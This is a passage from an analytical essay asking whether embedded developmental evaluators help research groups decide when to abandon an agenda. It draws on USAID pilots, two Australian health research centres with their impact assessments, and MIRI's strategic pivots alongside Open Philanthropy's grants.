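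### What participants thought and what it cost

At the end of the two completed pilots, the researchers sent a survey to 49 participants. Thirty responded, and 26 of them finished it. According to the summary of the 2020 report, 96 per cent would recommend developmental evaluation to other organisations, but the body of the report puts that figure at 85 per cent, or 22 of the 26. Twenty-five, or 96 per cent, wanted their own organisation to continue using it, seven of them with changes. The four who would not recommend it to others had all taken part in the Cambodian pilot.

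Most respondents also thought developmental evaluation was better than traditional evaluation at giving timely feedback and helping a programme adapt. These ratings are good even after the correction. However, the evaluators chose who received the survey, although the researchers tried to include people with negative views. The researchers did not carry out the evaluations, and they published a frank account of the failed one, but they belonged to the consortium that ran the pilots and so were judging their partners' work.

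The survey excluded the food bureau because the pilot there never became a real developmental evaluation. That makes sense for learning what the approach is like when it works. But a research group deciding whether to hire an evaluator also has to consider the chance that the work never gets going, as happened in one of these three trials.

Of the respondents, 52 per cent said they did not know whether the approach was cost-effective, and 24 per cent did not know whether it saved time. In Cambodia, USAID paid for everything, and many participants did not know how much it spent. The USAID staff who responded there rated the approach's cost-effectiveness at an average of 1.5 out of 5, where 3 means about the same as traditional evaluation. The partner organisations rated it 3.7. The gap may mean little because only three USAID staff responded, but theirs are the only ratings from the organisation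 that paid.

The published accounts of the pilots describe the types of expense in detail but give very little information about the amounts. The budget chapter of Social Impact's guide for funders, *Implementing Developmental Evaluation* (2019), lists categories of expense without dollar totals. They include the evaluator's salary, a support person, workshops, travel, software and a reserve of 3 to 4 per cent for unexpected data collection. The guide recommends running an evaluation for at least 12 months and allowing two to three months to find the evaluator. One senior USAID official called having an evaluator "a luxury from a resource standpoint" and doubted that the agency could hire enough evaluators to use the approach widely.

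USAID Learning Lab describes a fourth pilot, which began in mid-2020 to support the agency's digital strategy. The evaluator reduced her hours so that the work could last longer, and USAID's (2023) study of the pilot again had no comparison group. USAID Learning Lab's *Developmental Evaluation Case Study Series* gives more examples, with the design of each evaluation and lessons for people who want to run one. Case studies like these help an evaluator plan the work, but they cannot show whether organisations do better with an evaluator than without one.

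The innovation hub's seven teams joined in phases, so the researchers could have made a rough comparison between early joiners and teams still waiting. But the teams chose when to join, so the keenest probably went first, and with seven teams the researchers could have detected only a very large effect. USAID will not run a better test, because the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department.

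### A full-time evaluator in a small group

A large agency can absorb one more salary, but a full-time evaluator working with five researchers would be one person in six. If the evaluator costs as much as a researcher and stays for a two-year grant, that is 24 person-months. To save that much time, the evaluator would have to get five researchers to abandon an agenda that will fail 4.8 months sooner than they otherwise would. With 20 researchers, 1.2 months would be enough.

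In the invented case, an evaluator who brought the retraining test forward from month 10 to month 3 would have saved 35 person-months. If the group would have run the test in month 5 anyway, the evaluator could have saved at most ten person-months, and the group would have done better to hire another researcher. This arithmetic counts all time on the failed agenda as wasted, although researchers learn from failures. It also leaves out the time researchers would spend in meetings with the evaluator.

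The USAID pilots do not show that an evaluator can bring a decision forward by five months. The closest evidence is a remark about change happening sooner from the Cambodian participant, who did not say how much sooner. On present evidence, a full-time evaluator looks hard to justify for a group of five, unless somebody else pays or the group has a history of persisting with failing work for a long time.

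A half-time evaluator would need to save only 2.4 months over the same two years. But Social Impact warns that organisations that tried the approach on a "shoestring budget", often with one part-time evaluator, reportedly found it quite challenging, particularly for the evaluator. Several small groups could instead share one evaluator, as the hub's teams did. A participant there complained that the evaluator's attention "definitely waned" as more teams joined, and that the team had to make changes on its own before it was quite ready. Two or three groups would probably be more manageable than seven, if they trusted the evaluator not to pass unpublished results between them.

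The hub's funding model may also be worth copying. One USAID office funded the start, and other teams could contribute once they had seen the work. This lets a sceptical group try an evaluator without giving up a researcher's salary. But the first funder has to accept that some groups will take the help and never contribute, as two of the four teams in the hub's survey did.

Giving the job to someone already on staff looks like the cheapest option. Chris Thompson of Social Impact writes that studies have not established a significant difference in overall cost between internal and external evaluators, because budgets vary so much. He says internal evaluators usually get easier access to a programme's data, but external ones are more likely to share negative findings. He adds that internal evaluators tend to concentrate on small adjustments rather than changes of strategy. His firm sells external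 evaluation, so it has an interest in the comparison. But a tendency to focus on small adjustments is plausible, and it would be a serious drawback for a research group that wants help deciding whether to abandon its agenda.

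## An Australian health research centre with an evaluator on staff

The Centre for Research Excellence in Integrated Quality Improvement is a closer match to an alignment group than any of the USAID pilots because it did research, whereas the USAID evaluators worked with people who ran aid programmes. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the Centre from November 2014 to November 2019 to improve primary health care for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Its members studied continuous quality improvement, in which a clinic measures its care, changes something, checks whether the change helped, and starts again.

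The centre was much larger and looser than a group of five researchers. It had 18 projects with investigators from 27 organisations, and it welcomed new members throughout. Researchers, clinic staff and health officials met in person twice a year to plan projects and discuss results. Some of them had worked together for more than 15 years.

Bailie, Laycock and colleagues (2020) report in *Using developmental evaluation to enhance continuous reflection, learning and adaptation* that the centre's leaders at first gave the evaluation to the project manager, who also had to set up agreements, policies and committees. In late 2016 the management committee decided that the job should be mainly evaluation, with project management second. Jodie Bailie started in the new post in January 2017. The developmental evaluation had therefore been nobody's main job for more than two years of the five-year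 grant.

### Two reviews and a log

Bailie worked largely from records the centre already kept, such as minutes, attendance lists, feedback forms and project applications. When members decided to change something, the team recorded the decision in an evaluation log as well as in the minutes.

The biggest projects were reviews in Year 2 and Year 4. Both covered what the centre had produced, how far it was meeting its aims and how to run it better. The Year 4 review also assessed progress on the problems from Year 2, examined Indigenous leadership in detail and set priorities for the last 15 months. Bailie took the findings to the management committee and then to the whole network at one of its twice-yearly meetings, where members helped decide how to respond.

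The 2020 paper describes the interviews inconsistently. In one passage, the Year 4 Review included 28 members of the centre and 36 outsiders. In another, the review included 28 interviews, and the team then did 36 more to explore themes that had come up. Bailie, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological pluralism for better evaluations of complex interventions*, give the second version, which is probably right. The difference affects how much weight the interviews deserve. If the 36 were outsiders, most interviewees had little reason to favour the centre. In the second version, the interviewees were the centre's researchers, its management committee and participants in its meetings and projects.

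Developmental evaluation is meant to give feedback within days or weeks, so two large reviews in five years is slow. Bailie also raised problems at committee meetings as they came up, but the published accounts do not give dates for the resulting changes, so readers cannot tell how quickly the centre acted. The invented group in the first section gave up its agenda after ten months, so a Year 2 review would have come too late to help. Outsiders can at least read some of the findings, because the centre published its Year 4 Review and a final report. Both appear in APO's *Centre of Research Excellence in Integrated Quality Improvement*, a page in an online library of policy documents.

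### What the centre changed

The table summarises the main changes that the team attributes to the evaluation.

| Problem | What the centre did |
|---|---|
| Too few clinic staff came to meetings | Paid for them to attend, varied the location and gave them sessions to present their own work |
| Too few Indigenous people took part or led | Invited people by phone instead of email, added an Indigenous researcher to the leadership and required an Indigenous leader or co-leader on new projects |
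| The centre's agreed principles were not prominent enough | Discussed them at the start of every meeting and used them as criteria for seed grants |
| Members wanted more training | Ran webinars and masterclasses, and funded a 12-month post to develop research skills |
| Findings had too little influence on policy and practice | Wrote submissions to government, briefed officials and trained members to use social media |
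| Members wanted more news of the network | Started a monthly email, which became a newsletter |
| The centre needed priorities for further research | Held workshops to choose them, then applied for money for a successor centre |

Bailie and colleagues give 13 examples of such changes in the 2020 paper. Twelve concern meetings, leadership, training, communication or record-keeping. The team even looked into the best time to send the newsletter and settled on Tuesdays or Thursdays, at 10 am or 2 pm.

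Some of these changes may have affected what the centre studied. The share of people at the twice-yearly meetings who were Indigenous or represented Indigenous organisations rose from 27 per cent at the first meeting to 44 per cent at the last. In Indigenous health, who attends such meetings plausibly affects which questions researchers ask. The new rules for seed grants and project leaders could also have changed which studies went ahead, and the last example in the list was about what to study next.

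Even so, the published accounts don't mention any project the centre stopped or hypothesis it gave up because of the evaluation. The centre held to the end its central hypothesis that quality improvement would lead to better care in Indigenous health services. It may have been right to keep it, since its own research found some improvements in clinical care. But the case offers no evidence on whether an embedded evaluator can help researchers abandon an agenda. It does suggest that if nobody asks about the science, an evaluator will work on things like attendance and newsletters, because they are easier to measure than the promise of a research programme and the people who run them are less likely to take offence.

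The evaluation changed direction more than the research did. The original plan combined the developmental work with a study of the members' network and an assessment of impact and costs. When members said that the centre's principles mattered to them, the evaluators added a study, with 35 interviews, of how people applied those principles. They also traced who had written papers with whom since 2002 and analysed why the centre worked. Bailie and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 appraisal that evaluators who respond to every new issue can get distracted by interesting but less important ones, and that members can tire of questions. A small alignment group might have time for one of these extra studies, but would do better to use that time to check whether its latest experiment was a fair test.

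The Southeastern Coastal Center for Agricultural Health and Safety, a newer American centre, had a similar experience. It opened in 2016 and had more than 45 staff from six universities, with an evaluation team from the start. Mitchell, Israel and colleagues report in *From plan to action* that the team asked a third party to survey the staff and remove anything that might identify them. Twenty-one of 45 people replied. They worked well within their own teams, but several did not know what the other teams were doing. The evaluators responded with quarterly reports that compared each team's progress with the grant proposal and described the gaps. They published these online, partly so that staff would take more care over the data.

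The main changes were again in communication and reporting. The quarterly reports would help a funder notice within months that a project had stalled, but not judge a team that had deliberately stopped work on it because they had found a good reason to do something else.

### An evaluator who is also a manager

Bailie was evaluating a centre she helped to run, so if a meeting went badly, she might have to report on her own planning. She had also worked with many of the members on earlier projects. Bailie and colleagues say the boundary between her two roles was difficult to define and often blurred.

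An evaluator in this position can be biased without being dishonest. She is likely to share her colleagues' assumptions, know how hard they worked and want the centre to continue. The 2024 self-critique *Reflecting on the quality of a methodologically pluralist evaluation* credits the evaluation with a crucial role in winning funding for the successor centre. If the centre's members expected that at the time, they had a reason to prefer findings that would look good in a funding application.

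The problem is worse when the evaluator also has her own research to finish. *Managing Tensions Between Evaluation and Research* (Rey, Tremblay and Brousselle) describes two Canadian health projects in which a researcher tried to act as developmental evaluator. At a Montreal hospital, the staff wanted quick literature reviews and patient questionnaires, while the researcher wanted general findings about how such projects become established. She spent a year becoming part of the team and collected none of the data planned for her study. The hospital then hired a separate consultant to support the project's development, which left her with few chances to influence decisions.

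The second researcher evaluated a training programme for health professionals while helping to develop it. Rey and colleagues observe that she was therefore partly evaluating her own work, and had to treat her feedback as a possible cause of the results. Her theoretical analysis also took far longer than the staff could wait for advice. Both projects eventually abandoned the developmental approach, although the researchers still thought that working so closely with the staff had taught them a lot.

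An alignment group that made one of its own researchers the evaluator would probably face all of these difficulties. That person would have papers to finish, including some about the agenda under evaluation. At a minimum, the evaluator should not be a co-author of the work whose future the group is deciding.

The main argument for accepting the risk of bias is that an outsider would have learned less, and later. Bailie attended management committee meetings, so she heard about problems early and could get the centre to act on them. She also already knew the field and the people in it. In alignment research, too, many of the people who can judge whether an experiment was sound already know one another, so a funder that insists on a stranger may get an evaluator who misses the important questions.

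The centre's safeguards were sensible, if incomplete. Two researchers collected the data, people who were not active in the centre joined the analysis, and the team checked the interviews against other sources. A working group of evaluators held fortnightly calls from mid-2017, and one of its members, an experienced developmental evaluator, mentored Bailie. However, the group's chair, Roxanne Bainbridge, was also one of the centre's chief investigators. A group chaired by an investigator can catch a badly designed survey but is less likely to question whether the centre is working on the right problem.

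The evaluation's most persistent criticism was that Indigenous people had too little say in running the centre, and the leadership changed as a result. Afterwards, three Indigenous and three non-Indigenous members assessed the evaluation itself against 14 questions from a tool for judging research with Indigenous communities. The two groups met separately at first, to reduce the effect of power differences, and then compared their assessments. They disagreed about whose views counted as the community's voice. One Indigenous member wrote, "You feel the weight of being the lone voice". Bailie and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that the evaluation had met every standard to some extent, but none to their full satisfaction.

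A research group could easily copy this procedure by having junior staff write down their view of an agenda before they discuss it with its founder. This would avoid the mistake at the Cambodian workshop, where people voted in front of their bosses. But the centre's members all wanted more Indigenous leadership, at least in principle. Their evaluator never had to tell them that their main idea was wrong, which is harder than telling a group that it has fallen short of its own values.

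### What a separate assessment can measure

As another safeguard, the centre planned to have its impact and costs assessed alongside the developmental work. Bailie and colleagues say this eased concerns about starting without a theory of change. But the assessment covered only particular research projects, and the team does not appear to have published a return on the whole grant. For the centre as a whole, it published mostly a list of outputs, including about 90 papers, 24 affiliated students and AU$32 million in further research grants. The safeguard was therefore weaker than planned, and the funder had no independent figure to compare with the evaluator's account.

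Another centre that the same council funded, the Centre for Research Excellence in Stroke Rehabilitation and Brain Recovery, shows what such a figure would have looked like. It also ran from 2014 to 2019. In *Impact assessment of the Centre for Research Excellence in Stroke Rehabilitation*, Ramanathan, Lynch and colleagues (2023) counted outputs such as papers and training events, compared costs with whatever benefits they could express in money, and described how the centre's work had been useful.

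They put the total cost at AU$3.9 million, which included the council's AU$2.5 million grant, AU$0.4 million for senior researchers' unpaid time, and almost AU$1 million for the time people spent at the centre's events. They put the benefits at AU$18.8 million, a return of AU$4.82 for every dollar.

Researchers had raised about 98 per cent of the AU$18.8 million, nearly all of it in grants and consultancies. The rest was the extra lifetime income that 14 people could expect from having completed PhDs. None of it measured better health. A grant pays for research that may or may not help stroke patients, so counting it as a benefit is rather like counting a company's bank loans as profit. Some of the fellowships even came from the council that had funded the centre.

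The figure also depends on how much credit the centre deserves. Its researchers had raised AU$68.3 million, and the assessors asked each recipient to rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, how much the centre had helped. Based on these ratings, the assessors credited the centre with a little over a quarter of the money. The method would still have shown a small profit if the centre had deserved credit for only 6 per cent. The assessors had no comparison group and, as they acknowledge, could not tell what would have happened without the centre.

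A funder of alignment research should be especially wary of this measure. The invented group that switched agendas out of boredom and because other funders were paying for the new one would score very well, while a group that dropped a fashionable agenda because its experiments had failed would score poorly, at least until it found new donors.

Some of the most useful results were not given a dollar value. The centre helped spread the findings of a large trial which showed that getting stroke patients out of bed very early could be dangerous, and guidelines dropped the practice. The trial showed what not to do, as did the invented group's discovery that retraining restores dangerous knowledge. Ramanathan and colleagues describe the trial, but the AU$18.8 million includes nothing for it.

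Still, the council could learn things from the assessment that it could not learn from a developmental evaluation like Bailie's. The assessors counted the full cost, including other people's time, and asked whether each benefit would have happened without the centre. If assessors did the same for every centre, the council could compare them, though on this measure it would mainly learn which were best at raising money. Bailie's work was meant to help one centre run better, so a funder could not use it to judge whether it should have funded a different one.

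The stroke assessors were also slightly more independent than Bailie. They were impact specialists and health economists who did not belong to the centre's leadership. But they worked at one of the two institutes that supplied most of its researchers, drew up some of the measures with its management committee, and spent much of their time teaching its members how to make research more useful. The assessment cost AU$139,341, nearly 6 per cent of the grant, and the centre paid for it from its budget. The assessors had also planned regular feedback, but most researchers were too busy to take it up.

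Other Australian assessments have used the same framework and produced similar headline results. *The impact of a regionally based translational cancer research collaborative in Australia* reports that an alliance of cancer researchers used $9.7 million to secure $43.8 million in further funding and support. With different assumptions, the $43.8 million could be as low as $20.5 million or as high as $160.5 million.

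Bailie later led an assessment of a disability research centre that had cost AU$5.4 million and helped to bring in about AU$40 million more. The centre's chief investigators estimated that it deserved credit for 75 per cent of the money its researchers had raised. By the stroke centre's method, the return would have been more than seven dollars for every dollar spent. In *Impact assessment of a national research collaboration improving health outcomes*, Bailie, Dickinson and colleagues (2026) refused to give that figure because they thought it would be misleading. They treated the new grants as an intermediate outcome, and a later evaluation might well count those grants as a cost.

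They recommend using developmental evaluation while a collaboration is running and assessing the collaboration as a whole rather than project by project. They acknowledge a gap in their evidence because everyone they interviewed had stayed with the centre. People who left early may have thought less of the centre, and nobody had recorded how many there were. When an alignment group pivots, the people who leave may well be those who most wanted to keep the old agenda, so an evaluator who interviews only those who stayed will probably hear that the decision was right.

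## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its changes of direction

Unlike the organisations in the previous sections, MIRI has given up its main idea. The nonprofit, based in Berkeley, California, has done so more than once and has published its reasons. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem. It spent most of 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in the risks of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work.

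### From mathematical theory to a public campaign

MIRI published its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that a superintelligent system would by default have reasons to acquire resources, because having more resources makes nearly all goals easier to meet. MIRI wanted a precise theory of how such a system should reason and make decisions. Textbook theories describe a reasoner that is separate from its world, but a real AI system would be part of the world, much smaller than it, and would have to reason about itself.

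One of the problems was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has worked out yet. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi would sensibly give each possible digit one chance in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, so every answer must have a probability of 0 or 1. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a way around this called logical induction. They hoped such results would make people less confused about the problem, but did not expect anyone to build an AI system out of logical induction. They compared the state of the field to planning a Moon landing before Newton.

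In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from present-day machine learning, and a year later it began a third. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that senior staff now expected human-level AI sooner, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without a new conceptual breakthrough. They planned to explore some very preliminary ideas and publish nothing about them until at least late 2017.

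MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) outlined the new work. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in many small steps to improve its answers. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI was looking for an equally general method that people could understand from the start, and hired engineers to write software that would test its ideas. It kept the technical details private under a new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, which meant that most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them. MIRI also continued its Agent Foundations work.

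MIRI was optimistic, and Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in that update that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". By December 2019, MIRI was reporting "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), dated 21 December, quoted Soares's judgment that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new.

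In 2018, MIRI argued that its strengths lay in research, not outreach. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced a new strategy in which policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Later that year, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

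Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. By December, MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a governance team that drafts treaties and briefs officials (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Its work in 2026 has included policy memos and AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from its first fundraiser in six years, then $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these roughly tripled its reserves.

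### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI at length in 2016. At its request, MIRI chose five of its best recent results. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers included Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Logical induction was still secret, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, saw it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the agenda.

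Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it could fund. Overall, reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another got very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

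Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, a third of what it would have given each year to help MIRI grow as fast as possible. It did not fully trust its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI had also described the alignment problem years before most people took it seriously, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers in the field to think differently from the rest. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

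Three larger grants followed.

| Date | Amount | Period | Main reason for the size of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | To show that it saw value in MIRI without fully endorsing the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
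| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgments of the same committee |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably reassess MIRI in depth after two years, and was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research. It increased its support after one year. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but that it now had better grounds to think the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a reasonable way to fund long shots, but the review that changed its mind was about Agent Foundations, and MIRI was already shifting its main effort to the undisclosed research.

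Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and its 2020 write-up both say that the pros and cons were much the same as before. Neither describes a new review of the research, though the committee may have known more than it published. MIRI (2020) called the last grant the largest it had ever received, and calculated that Open Philanthropy would cover about 60 per cent of its predicted budget for two years. Ten months after the award, MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed.

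The four grants totaled $14.6 million, all for general support. MIRI could therefore change its agenda without breaking a promise, unlike the invented group in the first section, which had promised its funder three models. But Open Philanthropy had no agreed targets for judging the result.

### How MIRI decided, and what donors could see

MIRI based its 2020 and 2024 decisions on different kinds of evidence. In 2020 it dropped its main agenda in response to its own slow progress, which looked worse because staff thought dangerous AI might arrive soon. It had not yet chosen another agenda, so the pivot was incomplete. MIRI completed it in 2024, relying more on evidence about outside conditions, including how willing governments seemed to act.

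A year passed between MIRI's published disappointment with the results and its decision to give up. That seems reasonable for research this uncertain, although staff may have had doubts earlier. MIRI then took another three years to announce a new strategy, and spent at least $5.4 million in each of them, more than $16 million in total. Other research continued during that time, and a campaign for international agreements might have looked hopeless in 2021, so not all of this spending can be blamed on delay. But a funder would want to know which options MIRI considered in those years and why it rejected them.

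MIRI partly attributes the 2020 decision to its living arrangements during the pandemic, when many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet, fairly rural places. They reported faster feedback, more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 research. This suggests that a group can speed up its own decisions without an evaluator. However, MIRI spent about $600,000 more than it had forecast for 2020, largely because of relocation and Covid precautions.

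Outsiders could read MIRI's announcements but saw little of the evidence behind them. A donor reading its posts in early 2020 would have learned that MIRI was making steady progress, was a little disappointed and was still hiring. Its public papers were also available, but MIRI later warned that they were unrepresentative of its research.

### An evaluator sworn to secrecy

MIRI kept its research secret partly because it thought that a real understanding of how to build controllable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. This worry made researchers hold back from large areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process. MIRI also saw little point in explaining half-formed ideas to people who weren't interested in them.

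MIRI acknowledged in its 2018 update that secrecy would make it harder for donors to know whether its work was worth supporting. It accepted this partly because it was less short of money than before. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant presumably eased the shortage, and so may have helped MIRI to stop showing funders its work.

An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement could have told donors a lot about the team's progress without revealing the research. For example, the evaluator might have reported that the team had expected three results by the middle of 2019, had obtained one, and had not yet discussed why it had missed the other two.

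Open Philanthropy had already tried a confidential review in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction. It still expected to have "substantial uncertainty" about the result until MIRI wrote it up and reviewers examined it more thoroughly. MIRI then made the result public, and an outside expert's enthusiasm for it led to a grant more than seven times as large. Publication persuaded the funder more than the private review by two people it trusted.

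Few people have the skills for this job. Open Philanthropy struggled to find a suitable outside reviewer for one of the published papers, and after months of effort it was not confident that it fully understood MIRI's research. The undisclosed work also required programming and some knowledge of type theory, a branch of logic.

Finding an evaluator who is both trusted and independent is just as difficult. MIRI would probably have admitted Christiano, but he had worked with its researchers, and Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff partly to keep his collaborations out of the review. A secretive group is likely to admit only its friends, and Jodie Bailie's position at the Australian health centre showed how hard it is for a friend to be independent.

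Even a trusted evaluator could distract researchers by sitting in on their brainstorming and taking notes for a funder. Soares wrote that people don't realise how much attention they give to what others will think of their research until they spend a long time in a closed room. MIRI's evidence for this effect consists of its researchers' own reports, but the effect is plausible. The evaluator could instead meet the leaders once a month to ask what they had expected and what had happened. This would disturb the work less, but the evaluator would be less likely to hear junior staff's doubts.

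### Research without an early test

MIRI's theory of change could be tested decisively only in the far future, so no experiment in 2018 could have shown whether the plan was working. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future for humanity. People would first need time to decide what they wanted, which meant ending the period in which AI could cause a catastrophe. A responsible developer might do that with a limited, aligned AI system, if it was well ahead of its competitors and understood how the system worked. Leading researchers would therefore have to choose an understandable kind of AI early on, and MIRI hoped its research would help them do so. It believed that no existing developer met all its conditions.

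Expert opinion, which funders often rely on in such cases, was a weak guide here. Before the 2016 reviews, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Soares to predict the outcome. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reproduces his answers. For three of the four papers, he thought outside reviewers would most likely respond "meh", with probabilities of 57 to 65 per cent. He was broadly right about the lukewarm reception, but he had given only a 10 per cent chance of a "good" to the paper that impressed its outside reviewer. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called a certain result incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in its proofs and said that they left the result unestablished. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

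Yudkowsky argued before the reviews that the most useful ideas would have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Results that looked difficult would be a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right, but on this view almost any review is compatible with success. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 70 per cent of the time if MIRI was making substantial progress and 90 per cent of the time if it wasn't. An undecided funder who gets an unimpressed review should lower its estimate of the probability of substantial progress only from 50 to 44 per cent.

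That leaves the researchers' own expectations. For a few years Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each of its public research problems and later scored the results from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI published the scores in 2017.

| Problem | 2015 predicted | 2015 achieved | 2016 predicted | 2016 achieved | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related questions | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
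| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about more capable systems | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating designers' errors | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Five of the ten completed predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. Work on tolerating errors fell two points short of the prediction in both years, and MIRI classed most of its machine learning agenda under this problem and the one below it. After the second miss, an embedded evaluator could have asked whether MIRI should change the agenda's staff, change its approach or end it. MIRI seems to have noticed the shortfall itself, since it predicted only limited progress on both problems for 2017.

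An obvious weakness of the scores is that Soares was marking his own organisation's work. He gave logical uncertainty the top score in both years, while most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by the papers on it. Some of the difference may be due to logical induction, which most of the reviewers had not seen. But researchers can also meet all their expectations on a problem that turns out not to matter. Such scores can help a group notice that it is stuck, but a funder needs other evidence to judge whether the agenda is any good.

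Soares's predictions covered only public research, so they left out the work that mattered most to MIRI. The 2018 update says that many staff had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but it doesn't list the feats. An evaluator could probably have helped most by getting staff to write them down, in a sealed document if necessary. Since the new research involved software, some of the feats could have been concrete, such as a working program by a certain date and an explanation of what the team had learned from it.

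Such a decision log might also have helped explain why the project failed. In 2020, Soares did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Never finishing the programs would point towards poor execution or a harder problem than expected, while finishing them and learning nothing would make a flaw in the theory more likely. The reason for the failure matters for deciding whether to try again with different people.

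Writing a sentence or two about what the team expects wouldn't stop anyone from trying something odd. MIRI might still object, because a staff comment under its 2025 appeal for donations asked for the freedom to try many odd things "without exhaustive justification of each one", but a note that short would not be exhaustive.

Developmental evaluation would suit MIRI's present work better. A communications team can find out within weeks whether people understood an argument or whether a politician asked for a second meeting. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI said it needed someone to measure which arguments and types of communication were effective and "notice what's working and what's not". That is a large part of a developmental evaluator's job. But the final goal is still remote. A book can reach millions of readers without bringing governments closer to a treaty, and MIRI acknowledged it was too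 early to be confident about the book's impact.

### Failure or honest updating

MIRI's critics can point out that Open Philanthropy's advisers warned as early as 2016 that Agent Foundations was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI soon. Deep learning has since produced all of the most capable AI systems. After the warning, MIRI put its main effort into an alternative to gradient descent. The advisers had not reviewed that project, but MIRI wrote that people who weren't excited by its earlier theories probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. MIRI went ahead, and the project reached a dead end after about three years.

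MIRI's defenders can reply that it told donors in 2017 that most of what it tried would not work. When its main project failed, it said so plainly, although hardly anyone outside could have found out otherwise. It also held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans first. Few organisations are so frank soon after receiving their largest grant. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update praised the "impressive epistemic humility" of the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical skills and their optimism about alignment could do policy work. Soares appears to believe what he says. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.

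The undisclosed research failed by MIRI's own account, and MIRI was honest about it. That honesty doesn't show that the decision to pursue the research was sensible or that MIRI gave it up at the right time. Outsiders can't judge either without a record of what the team expected. MIRI's early warnings about AI were Open Philanthropy's strongest reason for supporting it, and they have held up much better than the research. But Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. That complaint matters more now that communication is MIRI's main work.

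Critics have another reason to be wary of the 2024 pivot. Soares wrote in 2020 that losing hope in MIRI's own approach had not made him more hopeful about other people's, and by 2024 MIRI thought it very unlikely that the whole field would succeed in time. These views are consistent, since someone who expects little from the alternatives has little hope left when their preferred approach fails. But the failed project had deliberately avoided the methods that most AI developers use, so its failure is weak evidence about whether researchers can make those methods safe. MIRI's pessimism about them has to rest on other evidence, and an embedded evaluator should have asked what that evidence was before the organisation changed its strategy.

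## The Alignment Research Center and the evaluation group that left it

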